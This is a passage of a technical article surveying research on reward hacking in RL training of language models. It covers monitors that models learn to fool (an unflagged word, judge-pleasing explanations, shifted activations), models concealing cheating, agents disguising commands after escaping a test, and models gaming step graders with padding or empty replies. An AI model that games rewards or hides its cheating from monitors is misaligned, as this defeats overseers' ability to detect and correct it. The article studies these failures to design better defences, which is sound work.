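The researchers found the same pattern in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for using any of four words, such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed", and a model trained with the penalty learned to use "indeed" consistently. Screening, which removes flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, also left high rates of undetected hacking across the six environments.

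These experiments don't show how often monitors fail in practice, because Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties would fail. Their RL tasks took a single turn, and their monitors never changed. Qwen's reviewing agent might well have noticed a hack that appeared in a quarter of attempts, and the team would then have added it to the list. Updating the list offers some protection against crude, common hacks, but less against hacks that the reviewing agent also mistakes for honest work.

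### How models learn to fool a monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors that a developer might use in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. They repeated each set-up ten times and checked every answer against the true tests to count the hacks the monitor missed. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the model's answers became incoherent. As in Ward and colleagues' RL experiments, each attempt was a single response, so the study measured outcome hacking without the complications of a long trajectory.

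Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run. The researchers tested two monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a prompted judge (the much larger Qwen3 235B). When they penalised the answers that either monitor flagged, the model still hacked in most runs.

The judge's accuracy fell as the models learned what it would accept. In runs trained against the judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The share of hacks that printed labelled test cases also rose, from 5% to 21%. The judge made more mistakes when either was present. Models trained against the probe first used hacks it already missed, then learned to shift their internal activations so that it missed more.

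Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. This separated a monitor's accuracy from its predictability, because the mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A monitor's score on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward.

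A second monitor may share the first one's weaknesses. In the runs trained against Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. Qwen's reviewing agent could have a similar problem, because an attempt that looks innocent to one language model may look innocent to another.

More specific monitors did better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of this hack from earlier runs, and it prevented hacking when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking in new runs, though the models still learned to shift their activations. This favours Qwen's approach of building its list from shortcuts that the model has used. A stronger judge, GLM 5.1, also helped. Models trained against it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B, even though the two judges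 had scored about the same on the fixed examples.

### Penalising or screening flagged attempts

A penalty discourages the flagged hack, but it also rewards the model for finding versions that the monitor misses. Screening drops the flagged attempt, so the model learns nothing from it directly, but hacks that the monitor misses still earn full reward.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, neither method worked best with every monitor. Screening stopped models from shifting their activations to avoid the probe, but some still used hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty. Generally, fewer runs hacked when penalties were stronger or monitors were set to flag more attempts. But with the strongest penalty, which was proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers as the models optimized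 mainly for avoiding the probe.

The rewards in the programming task also show why a penalty can fail when the model doesn't try to hide its hacking. A passing program earned 3.5 points, a failing one that compiled earned 0.5, and each flag subtracted 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points on average. At the time hacking typically began, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25 points on average after allowing for false alarms, which is more than a hack earned.

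The same calculation gives a general condition. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt passes, $d$ the chance that the monitor flags a hack, $f$ the chance that it flags an honest attempt, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty relative to the reward for passing. If a hack always passes the tests, honest work pays better on average when

$$\lambda (d - f) > 1 - s$$

The right-hand side is the honest failure rate, so difficult tasks require a better monitor or a larger penalty. With an honest success rate of 10%, the 90% accurate monitor would no longer be enough at $\lambda = 1$, because $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ is less than the failure rate of 0.9. This fits Thaman's finding that exploits became more common as honest work got longer. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues trained on easier problems without a monitor, 60% of runs hacked, compared with 100% on the harder set.

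Increasing the penalty can work well when the monitor recognises the hack. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a detector that reads a coding model's internal states. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the model's passes on the visible tests involved cheating. With $\lambda = 1$, the share was still 30% to 39% after 120 training steps. With $\lambda = 10$, it fell to 0.8%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 19.9%. These counts come from a separate judge, GPT-5.4, so they are more convincing than the training monitor's, although a language model can still miss hacks. Wong and colleagues trained their coding models for 400 steps, so 120 steps may have left less time for evasion to develop.

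No penalty helps if $d$ is zero. That explains why changing the penalty's size made so little difference in Ward and colleagues' puzzles, where the monitor could never flag the hack that became dominant.

### When concealment pays

The condition treats $d$ as fixed, but a model can lower it by hiding what it does. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) analyses this choice with a simple mathematical model. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that it can't solve the task. Cheating costs $k$ and concealing it costs a further $c$, measured in units of reward. The monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with the lower probability $d_K$. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

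$$d_O - d_K > c$$

If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, an agent does better by concealing its cheating unless the extra work offsets more than 60% of the reward. An agent that finds the official fix may need only a few extra commands to conceal that it used it.

When the agent is confident it can solve the task, the penalty can make it work honestly again. On tasks it can't solve, honest work gets no reward, so the penalty removes cheating only if $d_K > 1 - c - k$. If $c$ and $k$ are each 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating.

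Qwen's quality judge may therefore have helped prevent hacking. The Qwen researchers found that tasks their model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. By removing those tasks, the judge may have removed many of the situations that reward concealment. This is a guess, because the team didn't measure hacking with and without the judge.

Concealed cheating may also take time to appear. In Hochberg's model, the rarer it is when the penalty begins, the longer it takes to become more common than open cheating, and until then the penalty can seem to be working. In Qwen's training curves, the monitored model kept a high clean pass rate to the end of the run, but the monitor judged which passes were clean, so the rate could include cheating it missed.

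*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar analysis. When breaking a rule yields more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can teach an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle. The leap-year agent would then learn to avoid detectable visits to the pull request, without learning that it should write the fix itself. Baum argues that more training can make such an agent less safe because it gets better at evasion, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't solve the underlying problem. The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't predict how quickly a given model will learn to evade detection.

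Hochberg compares the penalty with two alternatives. One is to repair the flaw so that cheating earns nothing, whether or not anyone detects it. The other is to reward the agent for correctly reporting that it can't solve a task, which works if this reward exceeds what concealed cheating would earn. Hochberg notes that OpenAI leaves an attempt's reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag the attempt, because a penalty could train the model to hide misbehaviour. A flagged hack therefore keeps its reward, but training is less likely to teach the model to avoid the monitor.

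### Checking the passes that look clean

A developer can't find the missing hacks by collecting more of the same data. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They prove that a training record of prompts, responses and test results looks the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. A monitor with only that record therefore can't detect whether hacks exist. Even if some are known to exist, the monitor isn't guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are hacks. No correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

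Moya and colleagues define a hack as an accepted but incorrect response, which would exclude a copied official fix because the fix is correct. But the proof holds for any property that the test results don't reveal, including whether the agent passed by solving the problem itself.

Qwen's monitor can do better than this limit because its list contains information that the tests lack, such as the judgement that opening the upstream fix is cheating, so its success depends on how good those judgements are. More trajectories would not expose a kind of hack that is missing from the list and that the reviewing agent does not recognise.

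Checking whether a sample of accepted responses is correct can expose hacks that the monitor missed. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. For Qwen, it would be most useful to audit a random sample of the passes that the monitor had called clean. If reviewers checked 300 and found no hacks, they could be about 95% confident that hacks made up less than 1% of all the clean passes, provided they could recognise a hack. To catch copied fixes, they would need the full trajectory as well as hidden tests.

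Audits can also change what training rewards. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show that rare audits can deter misconduct when the penalty is large enough, the evidence survives concealment, and the agent can't learn in advance which attempts the developer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce what the agent gains from cheating or make concealment harder. Gans and Holden also find that violations that still occur under stronger auditing are better hidden.

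A coding agent's log of commands and network requests provides the evidence of shortcuts, so the developer has to keep that log out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochberg reports that the agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use.

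## Training on a step grader alone

A monitor can only reduce an agent's reward, and the agent still has to pass the tests. Some researchers have removed the final check from the reward, so the model is rewarded only for the scores that a process reward model (PRM) gives its steps. The sign of hacking is then that step scores rise while true success stays flat or falls. Two studies found this pattern, one in competition mathematics and one in a household game. Later results are more mixed, and some models trained on step scores alone did about as well as models trained on outcomes.

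### Two graders for competition mathematics

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from AIME 2024. The AIME is an American school math competition with 30 hard problems a year. The team used the correct answers only to track accuracy, not to compute the reward.

The model trained against one of two open PRMs. Skywork's PRM predicts after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step.

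With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The model's solutions became elaborate but were still wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had stopped doing mathematics and always wrote the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for a grader to penalize.

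Total hacking was close to 100% at the end of the Qwen run because the model gave the same empty reply every time. The Skywork run has no comparable figure because the study didn't separate hacking from honest errors among the wrong solutions that scored high.

Tiwari and colleagues also checked how PRMs scored ordinary solutions after a specific change. They used the same Qwen PRM, but a Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

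| Change | Average effect on Qwen PRM's score | Average effect on Skywork PRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Each PRM's weakness is consistent with how it was hacked. The Qwen PRM's score hardly changed when the question was missing, and the model trained against it learned to write a sentence that suits any question. The Skywork PRM lowered its score only slightly for an unfounded assumption, and the model trained against it wrote impressive-looking solutions that didn't work.

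The team also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions, and it worked almost as well on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that the search had not used. The same search failed against the Qwen PRM, even though the model learned to exploit that grader within 100 training steps. Adding a string doesn't remove a wrong step, which still sets the lowest score, but a model in training can learn to leave the step out. A grader's resistance to such a search is therefore weak evidence that a model won't learn to exploit it during training.

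### How much of the gain was style

The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics to find out what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding. They used AIME 2025 problems, which the model had not trained on. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, they should stay high after the rewording.

The untrained model's solutions had a mean score of 0.246. After training the mean was 0.641, and rewording reduced it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

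$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02, so testing on ordinary solutions gave little indication of how much wording would matter after training.

The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning. It remained after rewording, but so would the gain from a confident false claim, and accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The 43% is a rough figure because the team didn't reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop may come from rewording any weak solution.

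The experiment was also limited by its weak model, which could solve only an occasional AIME problem and so had little chance of raising its score honestly. It used few problems and had no comparison model rewarded for correct answers, though such a model would probably have learned very little, since nearly all its attempts would have failed. The study shows that a model that can solve very few of the problems can still learn to satisfy these graders, but not how a model that could already solve half of them would behave.

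*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares mathematics models trained on answer correctness alone, on a PRM alone, or on a mixture. When the only reward came from a PRM built by standard supervised training, training collapsed in under 50 iterations with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A PRM built without supervision worked better. The smaller model trained on it scored an average of 4 points higher across three benchmarks than the same model trained on answer correctness.

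But a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both PRMs before training ended. For hacked runs, the paper reports the accuracy at the last checkpoint before the hacking began. To match those results, a developer would need to know when to stop training, which requires some measure of success other than the PRM.

How a grader reaches its score also matters. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares models trained with different graders on three sets of mathematics problems. Training with a PRM that wrote out its checking before judging each step led to an average accuracy of 41.13%, compared with 38% for a reward based on the correct answers and 34.0% for a PRM that judged the steps directly. These figures measure only accuracy, so they would not reveal padding that did not change the final answer.

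### An agent in a household game

Grading an agent's step is harder than checking a line of algebra, because the grader has to predict what an action will lead to. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* describes a test in ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. In a typical task, the agent has up to 30 commands, such as "go to shelf 1", to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Choudhury built both the agent and its grader, AgentPRM, from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

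AgentPRM learns from the outcomes of sampled attempts. The agent plays each game several times, and each action gets a label based on how the attempts that included it turned out. If $s$ is the history of the game so far and $a$ is the next action, the label is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that took action $a$ after history $s$, $t$ is the turn when they took it, and $T$ is the number of turns. The reward $r_k$ is normally zero until the game ends, and the discount $\gamma$ can make a distant success count for less. Ignoring the discount, if eight attempts open by going to shelf 1 and six of them succeed, that opening gets a label of 0.75. The PRM learns to predict these labels, after which it can also score actions that no attempt has tried.

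Labels become less reliable later in a game. Two attempts share a history only if every action and reply so far has been identical, so the label for a late action may depend on a single result. In a forty-turn coding task, almost every turn's label would only record whether the attempt it came from passed. The PRM would then have to infer which turns had helped.

During RL, the PRM ranked alternative responses from the agent, and training made the preferred ones more likely. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation games kept rising. The paper doesn't describe what the agent did to earn the higher scores or how many trajectories involved hacking. The 12-point fall doesn't measure how often the agent hacked, since an agent can also pad its steps in games it wins.

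Choudhury then tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. If the agent had been exploiting the quirks of one PRM, the others should have given it lower scores, but all their scores rose. This was probably because all the data came from attempts by the same earlier agent, so none of the PRMs had learned about the behaviour that emerged later. Wong and colleagues similarly found that judges they hadn't used in training also became less accurate.

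Retraining the PRM on fresh attempts helped. Over Choudhury's three rounds, each with new attempts and a new PRM, success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%. The gains levelled off within each round, which *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* attributes to the agent exploiting the PRM beyond its training data. Better coverage may not be the only reason for the improvement, because each new set of attempts also contained more successes for the PRM to learn from.

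Success can also fall for reasons other than hacking. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% and then recovered, and the paper attributes the drop to noise in the PRM. Training became much steadier when the labels included information about a reference agent drawn from many more attempts.

Another grader in the paper, InversePRM, used no outcome rewards. It learned to tell an expert's moves from those of the agent's earlier versions, and Choudhury retrained it between rounds. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 86.6% in two rounds, close to the expert's 91.0%. A model trained only to imitate the same expert succeeded 63.4% of the time. So a step grader alone can greatly improve an agent, at least when the developer keeps updating the grader.

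### Later tests on agents

AgentPRM is an early result from February 2025, with one small model in one game. Like the AIME experiment, it had no matching agent trained directly on outcomes. Later agent studies often combine step and outcome rewards, so it is hard to isolate the step grader's effect. The video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* was trained on such a mixture, and its outcome reward fell as its process reward rose.

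A search agent trained on step scores alone did not collapse. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each step by comparing it with steps from a fixed set of successful attempts. An encoder mapped each step and its context to a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The method then computed how the current attempts would have to shift to match the successful ones, and gave higher scores to steps in regions where successful attempts were more common.

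The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores and used outcomes only to monitor progress. The outcome reward rose steadily, and the final agent was only slightly worse than one trained with outcome rewards. The method may have resisted hacking because it recalculates the comparison for each batch of attempts, so an agent that drifts from the known successes loses reward. AgentPRM, by contrast, has to estimate the value of unfamiliar steps. The same comparison could discourage an agent from finding a good strategy that none of the stored successes used. The test covered only one model on one kind of task, and Jiang and colleagues didn't count padded steps.

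In some tasks, a developer can directly score the state of the work after each step. *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (2026) reports that rewarding each intermediate drawing worked better than rewarding only the finished one. The comparison was of drawing quality, so it doesn't show how much either reward was hacked. It is also less relevant to fixing a bug, because the tests may keep failing until the last edit.

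### Why DeepSeek did not use PRMs

DeepSeek's developers had already decided against PRMs when they released R1 in January 2025, and they gave three reasons in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, they wrote that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training.

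The developers still found PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search. In those uses, the model that writes the answers doesn't learn from the PRM's scores, so it can't adapt to the PRM's mistakes.

The R1 team was similarly cautious with other learned graders. For general questions, where rules can't check the answer, the team trained R1 with reward models that predict human preferences. But it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

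The word "inevitably" in *DeepSeek-R1* is too strong given later results. The paper gives no figures in its discussion of PRMs, and some models have since finished training on step scores without a reported collapse. But the practical objection still holds, because the most successful agent experiments needed either a regularly updated PRM or constant comparison with known successes.

### Why a grader becomes less accurate during training

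A learned grader is reliable only on steps similar to those in its training data. Suppose a PRM for the leap-year bug was trained on runs from an earlier agent that nearly always ran the tests just after editing the code. Running the tests predicted success in those runs, so the PRM learned to score it highly. A later agent learns to earn the same score by running the tests without editing anything. The unchanged PRM still rewards this step, even though it no longer predicts success.

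*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two sources of error. Let $r_t$ be the PRM's score after step $t$, and $q_t^{\pi}$ the true chance that agent $\pi$ will succeed from that point. If the PRM learned from agent $\pi_1$ and now scores agent $\pi_2$, its error is

$$r_t - q_t^{\pi_2} = (r_t - q_t^{\pi_1}) + (q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2})$$

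The first bracket is the PRM's error about the agent it learned from. The second is the difference between the two agents, which would remain even if the PRM's estimates for the first agent were perfect. The paper applies this analysis to choosing among answers from a fixed model. In RL, $\pi_2$ changes with every update, so both errors can grow. The agent reaches situations that were not in the PRM's training data, and it continues from them differently than the agent that produced the labels would. In the paper's experiments with a visual mathematics PRM, overestimation was worse on problems unlike the training data.

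Training also steers the agent towards the PRM's overestimates. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, explain why with a standard result for RL that penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is a possible next step, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times less likely to write a useless step than a good one, but the PRM gives the useless step 0.9 and the good one 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score difference multiplies the useless step's relative probability by $e^6$, or about 400, which makes it 40% as likely as the good one. With $\beta = 0.05$, it becomes about 160 times *more* likely. A rare mistake in the grader can therefore end up dominating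 the agent's behaviour.

PRMs make many mistakes of this kind, partly because they are trained on far more correct steps than wrong ones and so learn to approve too readily. In PRM800K, the large set of human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because most wrong solutions contain a run of correct steps before the first error. One Qwen PRM that Agrawal and colleagues list recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Their training method teaches a PRM to rank a correct step above a plausible wrong one. It reduced the share of wrong steps approved from 69% to 47%, which would still leave an agent many approved mistakes to learn from.

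Developers can limit the drift by keeping the agent close to its previous version, as Choudhury did in each round, or by updating the grader. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, retrained the PRM at every training step on the agent's current attempts. They argue that this keeps the scores calibrated to the agent's current behavior. But their agents also earned outcome rewards, so their good results don't show that a continually updated PRM would be safe on its own. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that frequent updates are also expensive.

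Updating the PRM also requires new labels, which for a PRM like AgentPRM come from the outcome check. If the agent passes some of the new attempts at the leap-year task by opening the test file and changing the expected dates, the labels will mark those steps as leading to success. The PRM will then learn to reward them, even though the test result is no longer part of the agent's reward.

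## How step scores are combined, and which hacks follow

The rule for combining a PRM's step scores into a reward largely determines which step hack gets the highest reward. In the previous section's example with Qwen's PRM, the reward was the lowest step score, and the model learned to write one harmless sentence. If the reward had been the sum of the scores, a long solution full of mediocre steps would have gotten a higher reward than that sentence.

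Suppose a model writes three solutions to a math problem. The honest solution reaches the right answer in four steps. The padded solution makes twelve vague remarks and gets the answer wrong, but the PRM gives each remark a mildly favorable score. The empty solution is a single sentence in which the model promises to solve the problem carefully.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
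| Honest | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Padded | Twelve steps at 0.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Empty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The padded solution wins under a sum, and the empty one wins under a mean or a minimum. The honest solution never wins.

When step scores are summed, an extra step raises the reward if its score is above zero. When the reward is the minimum step score, an extra step can never raise it, and lowers it if that step is the worst so far. We should therefore expect models to pad their work with extra steps under a sum of positive scores, and to leave steps out under a minimum. Under a mean, an extra step raises the reward if it scores above the average so far, so a mean could lead to either hack, depending on whether the model can write easy steps that beat its own average.

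### Padding under a sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics. The reward was the sum of a solution's PRM scores, plus 5 points for a correct answer. With these weights, the honest solution above would earn 3.4 + 5 = 8.4, and the padded one would earn the same with a wrong answer. Adding a thirteenth vague remark would give the padded solution the higher reward.

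The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the PRM gave steps such as "ready" and "nothing" low scores of 0.12 and 0.13, but there were so many of them that the solution's scores summed to 146. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the MATH test problems, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

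Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProRL* why padding can take over so early. They trained a recommender system, not a language-model agent, to suggest a sequence of items that gradually leads a user from one genre to another, such as from science fiction to comedy. Its step rewards were positive on average. Within a few hundred updates, nearly all sequences had reached the ten-item limit and become almost identical. Early in training, attempts differ in length far more often than in quality, so the system learned to make sequences longer before it learned what to recommend. Hou and colleagues also proved that positive average step rewards drive the probability of stopping towards zero in a simplified system where that probability is the same after each step.

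Their remedy was to subtract the average step reward from every step, so that a typical extra step adds nothing. The average over all 17 steps in the example is about 0.75. Subtracting it gives the honest solution 0.4, the empty one 0.25 and the padded one −0.6, so the honest one now scores highest. But twelve padded steps at 0.9 each would total 1.8 after subtracting the same average, and the padded solution would score highest again. The remedy works only if padding scores no better than ordinary work. When Gao and colleagues normalised step scores the way GRPO's process version does, accuracy held at 29.7% after two passes through the data, then fell to 12.4% after five.

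Gao and colleagues had more success with two other changes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lose reward but can't earn any. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Nearly all the terms cancel when these are added up, so the total is the first step's score, however long the solution is. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point above the model rewarded only for correct answers. For this model, the changes prevented the damage from the PRM, but the results don't show that the PRM added much.

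Clip would not be safe from hacking without the reward for correct answers. With a threshold of 0.85, the honest solution totals −0.1, the padded one −1.8 and the empty one 0, so a model trained on the clipped scores alone would score highest by writing nothing of substance.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. The credit for step $t$ is

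$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $r_t, \dots, r_n$ are the scores of that step and all later ones, and $w$ is the worst step in the solution. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst one's score, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

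The team showed the difference with a wrong nine-step solution from its own training. The first three steps set out a plan, and the other six tried to carry it out. This PRM gave negative scores to the mistakes. When the scores were summed, the three planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps got negative credit. The whole solution scored 2.54, but stopping after the plan would have scored 2.71. So when scores can be negative, a sum can also reward a model for leaving out the steps where it might go wrong. PURE's rule made all nine steps less likely, the first wrong step most of all.

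When step scores were summed, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when the model also earned rewards for verified answers on a tenth of the problems. When the minimum step score was used instead, the best checkpoint trained on the PRM alone averaged 49.3% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model and 48.3% for a model trained only on verified answers.

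Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking, each with a different cause:

- **Planning without solving.** Under a sum, models wrote out how they would approach a problem and never did the calculation.
- **Putting everything in one step.** This came from the baseline, the average reward that the training method subtracts to judge whether an attempt did better than usual. When the team subtracted an average for every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps, so the PRM treated a long solution as a single step. Calculating the baseline per token avoided this.
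- **Writing nothing useful.** Under the minimum, models eventually replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and can't tell that no solution will follow, so it gave these replies high scores.

The last hack appeared in every run that used only the PRM, at about step 270 in the run the team plotted. After the rule changed, hacking started roughly ten times later and took a different form, but it still happened.

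Adding verified answers helped more. The team randomly chose about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and gave the model an extra reward for answering them correctly. An empty reply can't match a known answer, and the model couldn't tell which problems had one. Training stayed stable, and the average score rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Most of that increase came from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points, so the stable training is better evidence than the higher score that verified answers helped.

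Even the combined reward failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. Training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365, after long, repetitive solutions started to pass the answer check. The collapse took five updates. Giving these solutions zero reward barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed. The team tracked accuracy, rewards and repetition, but didn't report what share of solutions were hacks.

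### Longer and shorter solutions under an average

*ScalePRM* tested several ways of using a PRM's verdicts on each step. One of them rewarded a solution with

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where the PRM marks $k$ of the $n$ steps as correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the solution as a whole and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction $k/n$ is a mean, so the three-solution example suggests that answers would become very short. Instead, they became longer. The model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, mostly by splitting up simple arithmetic. Both solutions reached the right answer.

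An empty solution would have earned no reward, because the reward required a properly formatted answer. The model could still raise its mean step score by adding more correct steps. One wrong step in 19 leaves 94.7% of the steps correct, and one in 39 leaves 97.4%. After weighting, this difference adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But when the PRM gives every attempt in a GRPO group the same overall verdict, their rewards differ only by the fraction of correct steps, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Of the four reward designs compared, this one led to the lowest accuracy.

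Another design had the opposite effect. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earned $1/K$ and each wrong step lost $1/K$. The method then subtracted the average score of all steps in the group from each step's score. Suppose a group contains two entirely correct solutions, one with four steps and the other with one. The four steps score 0.25 each and the single step scores 1, so each solution totals 1. The average over the five steps is 0.4, and subtracting it from every step leaves the longer solution with a total of −0.6 and the shorter one with +0.6. Models trained this way learned to put the entire solution in a single step, as they had with PURE's faulty baseline. In both cases, adding steps increased the amount subtracted but not the total it was subtracted from.

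ScalePRM also reports a hack that doesn't depend on how the scores are combined. When the reward was only the grader's verdict on the whole response, with no format rules, models failed the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one they could solve, such as multiplying a small matrix by a number. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full reward. With PRMs, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero.

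An outcome grader collapsed too, though only after about 400 steps. It was also a language model, trained to judge the final answer without seeing the correct one, so its collapse doesn't show that an answer key would have failed. The evidence appears to be one training run per grader, so the later collapse is only weak evidence that judging only the outcome is safer. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it prevented this hack.

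These language-model experiments all used mathematics, where a model can start a new step at any point. An agent has less freedom to choose where a step ends, because its turn usually ends when it calls a tool. It could still add turns by re-running tests, or reduce them by putting a dozen commands into one script. These studies did not test how often agents would learn to do either under each rule.

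### Step rewards that can't change the best policy

Under all the rules so far, step scores can change which solution earns the most. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a developer can add step rewards without changing which policy is best. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has to take the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

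where $\Phi$, called the potential, assigns a number to every state, and $\gamma$ is again the discount.

For the leap-year bug, the potential could be a judge's estimate of the agent's chance of success. With $\gamma = 1$, a turn that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2, and a turn that undoes that progress loses 0.2. Re-running tests earns nothing if it leaves the estimate unchanged. Over an attempt of $T$ turns, the intermediate terms cancel:

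$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

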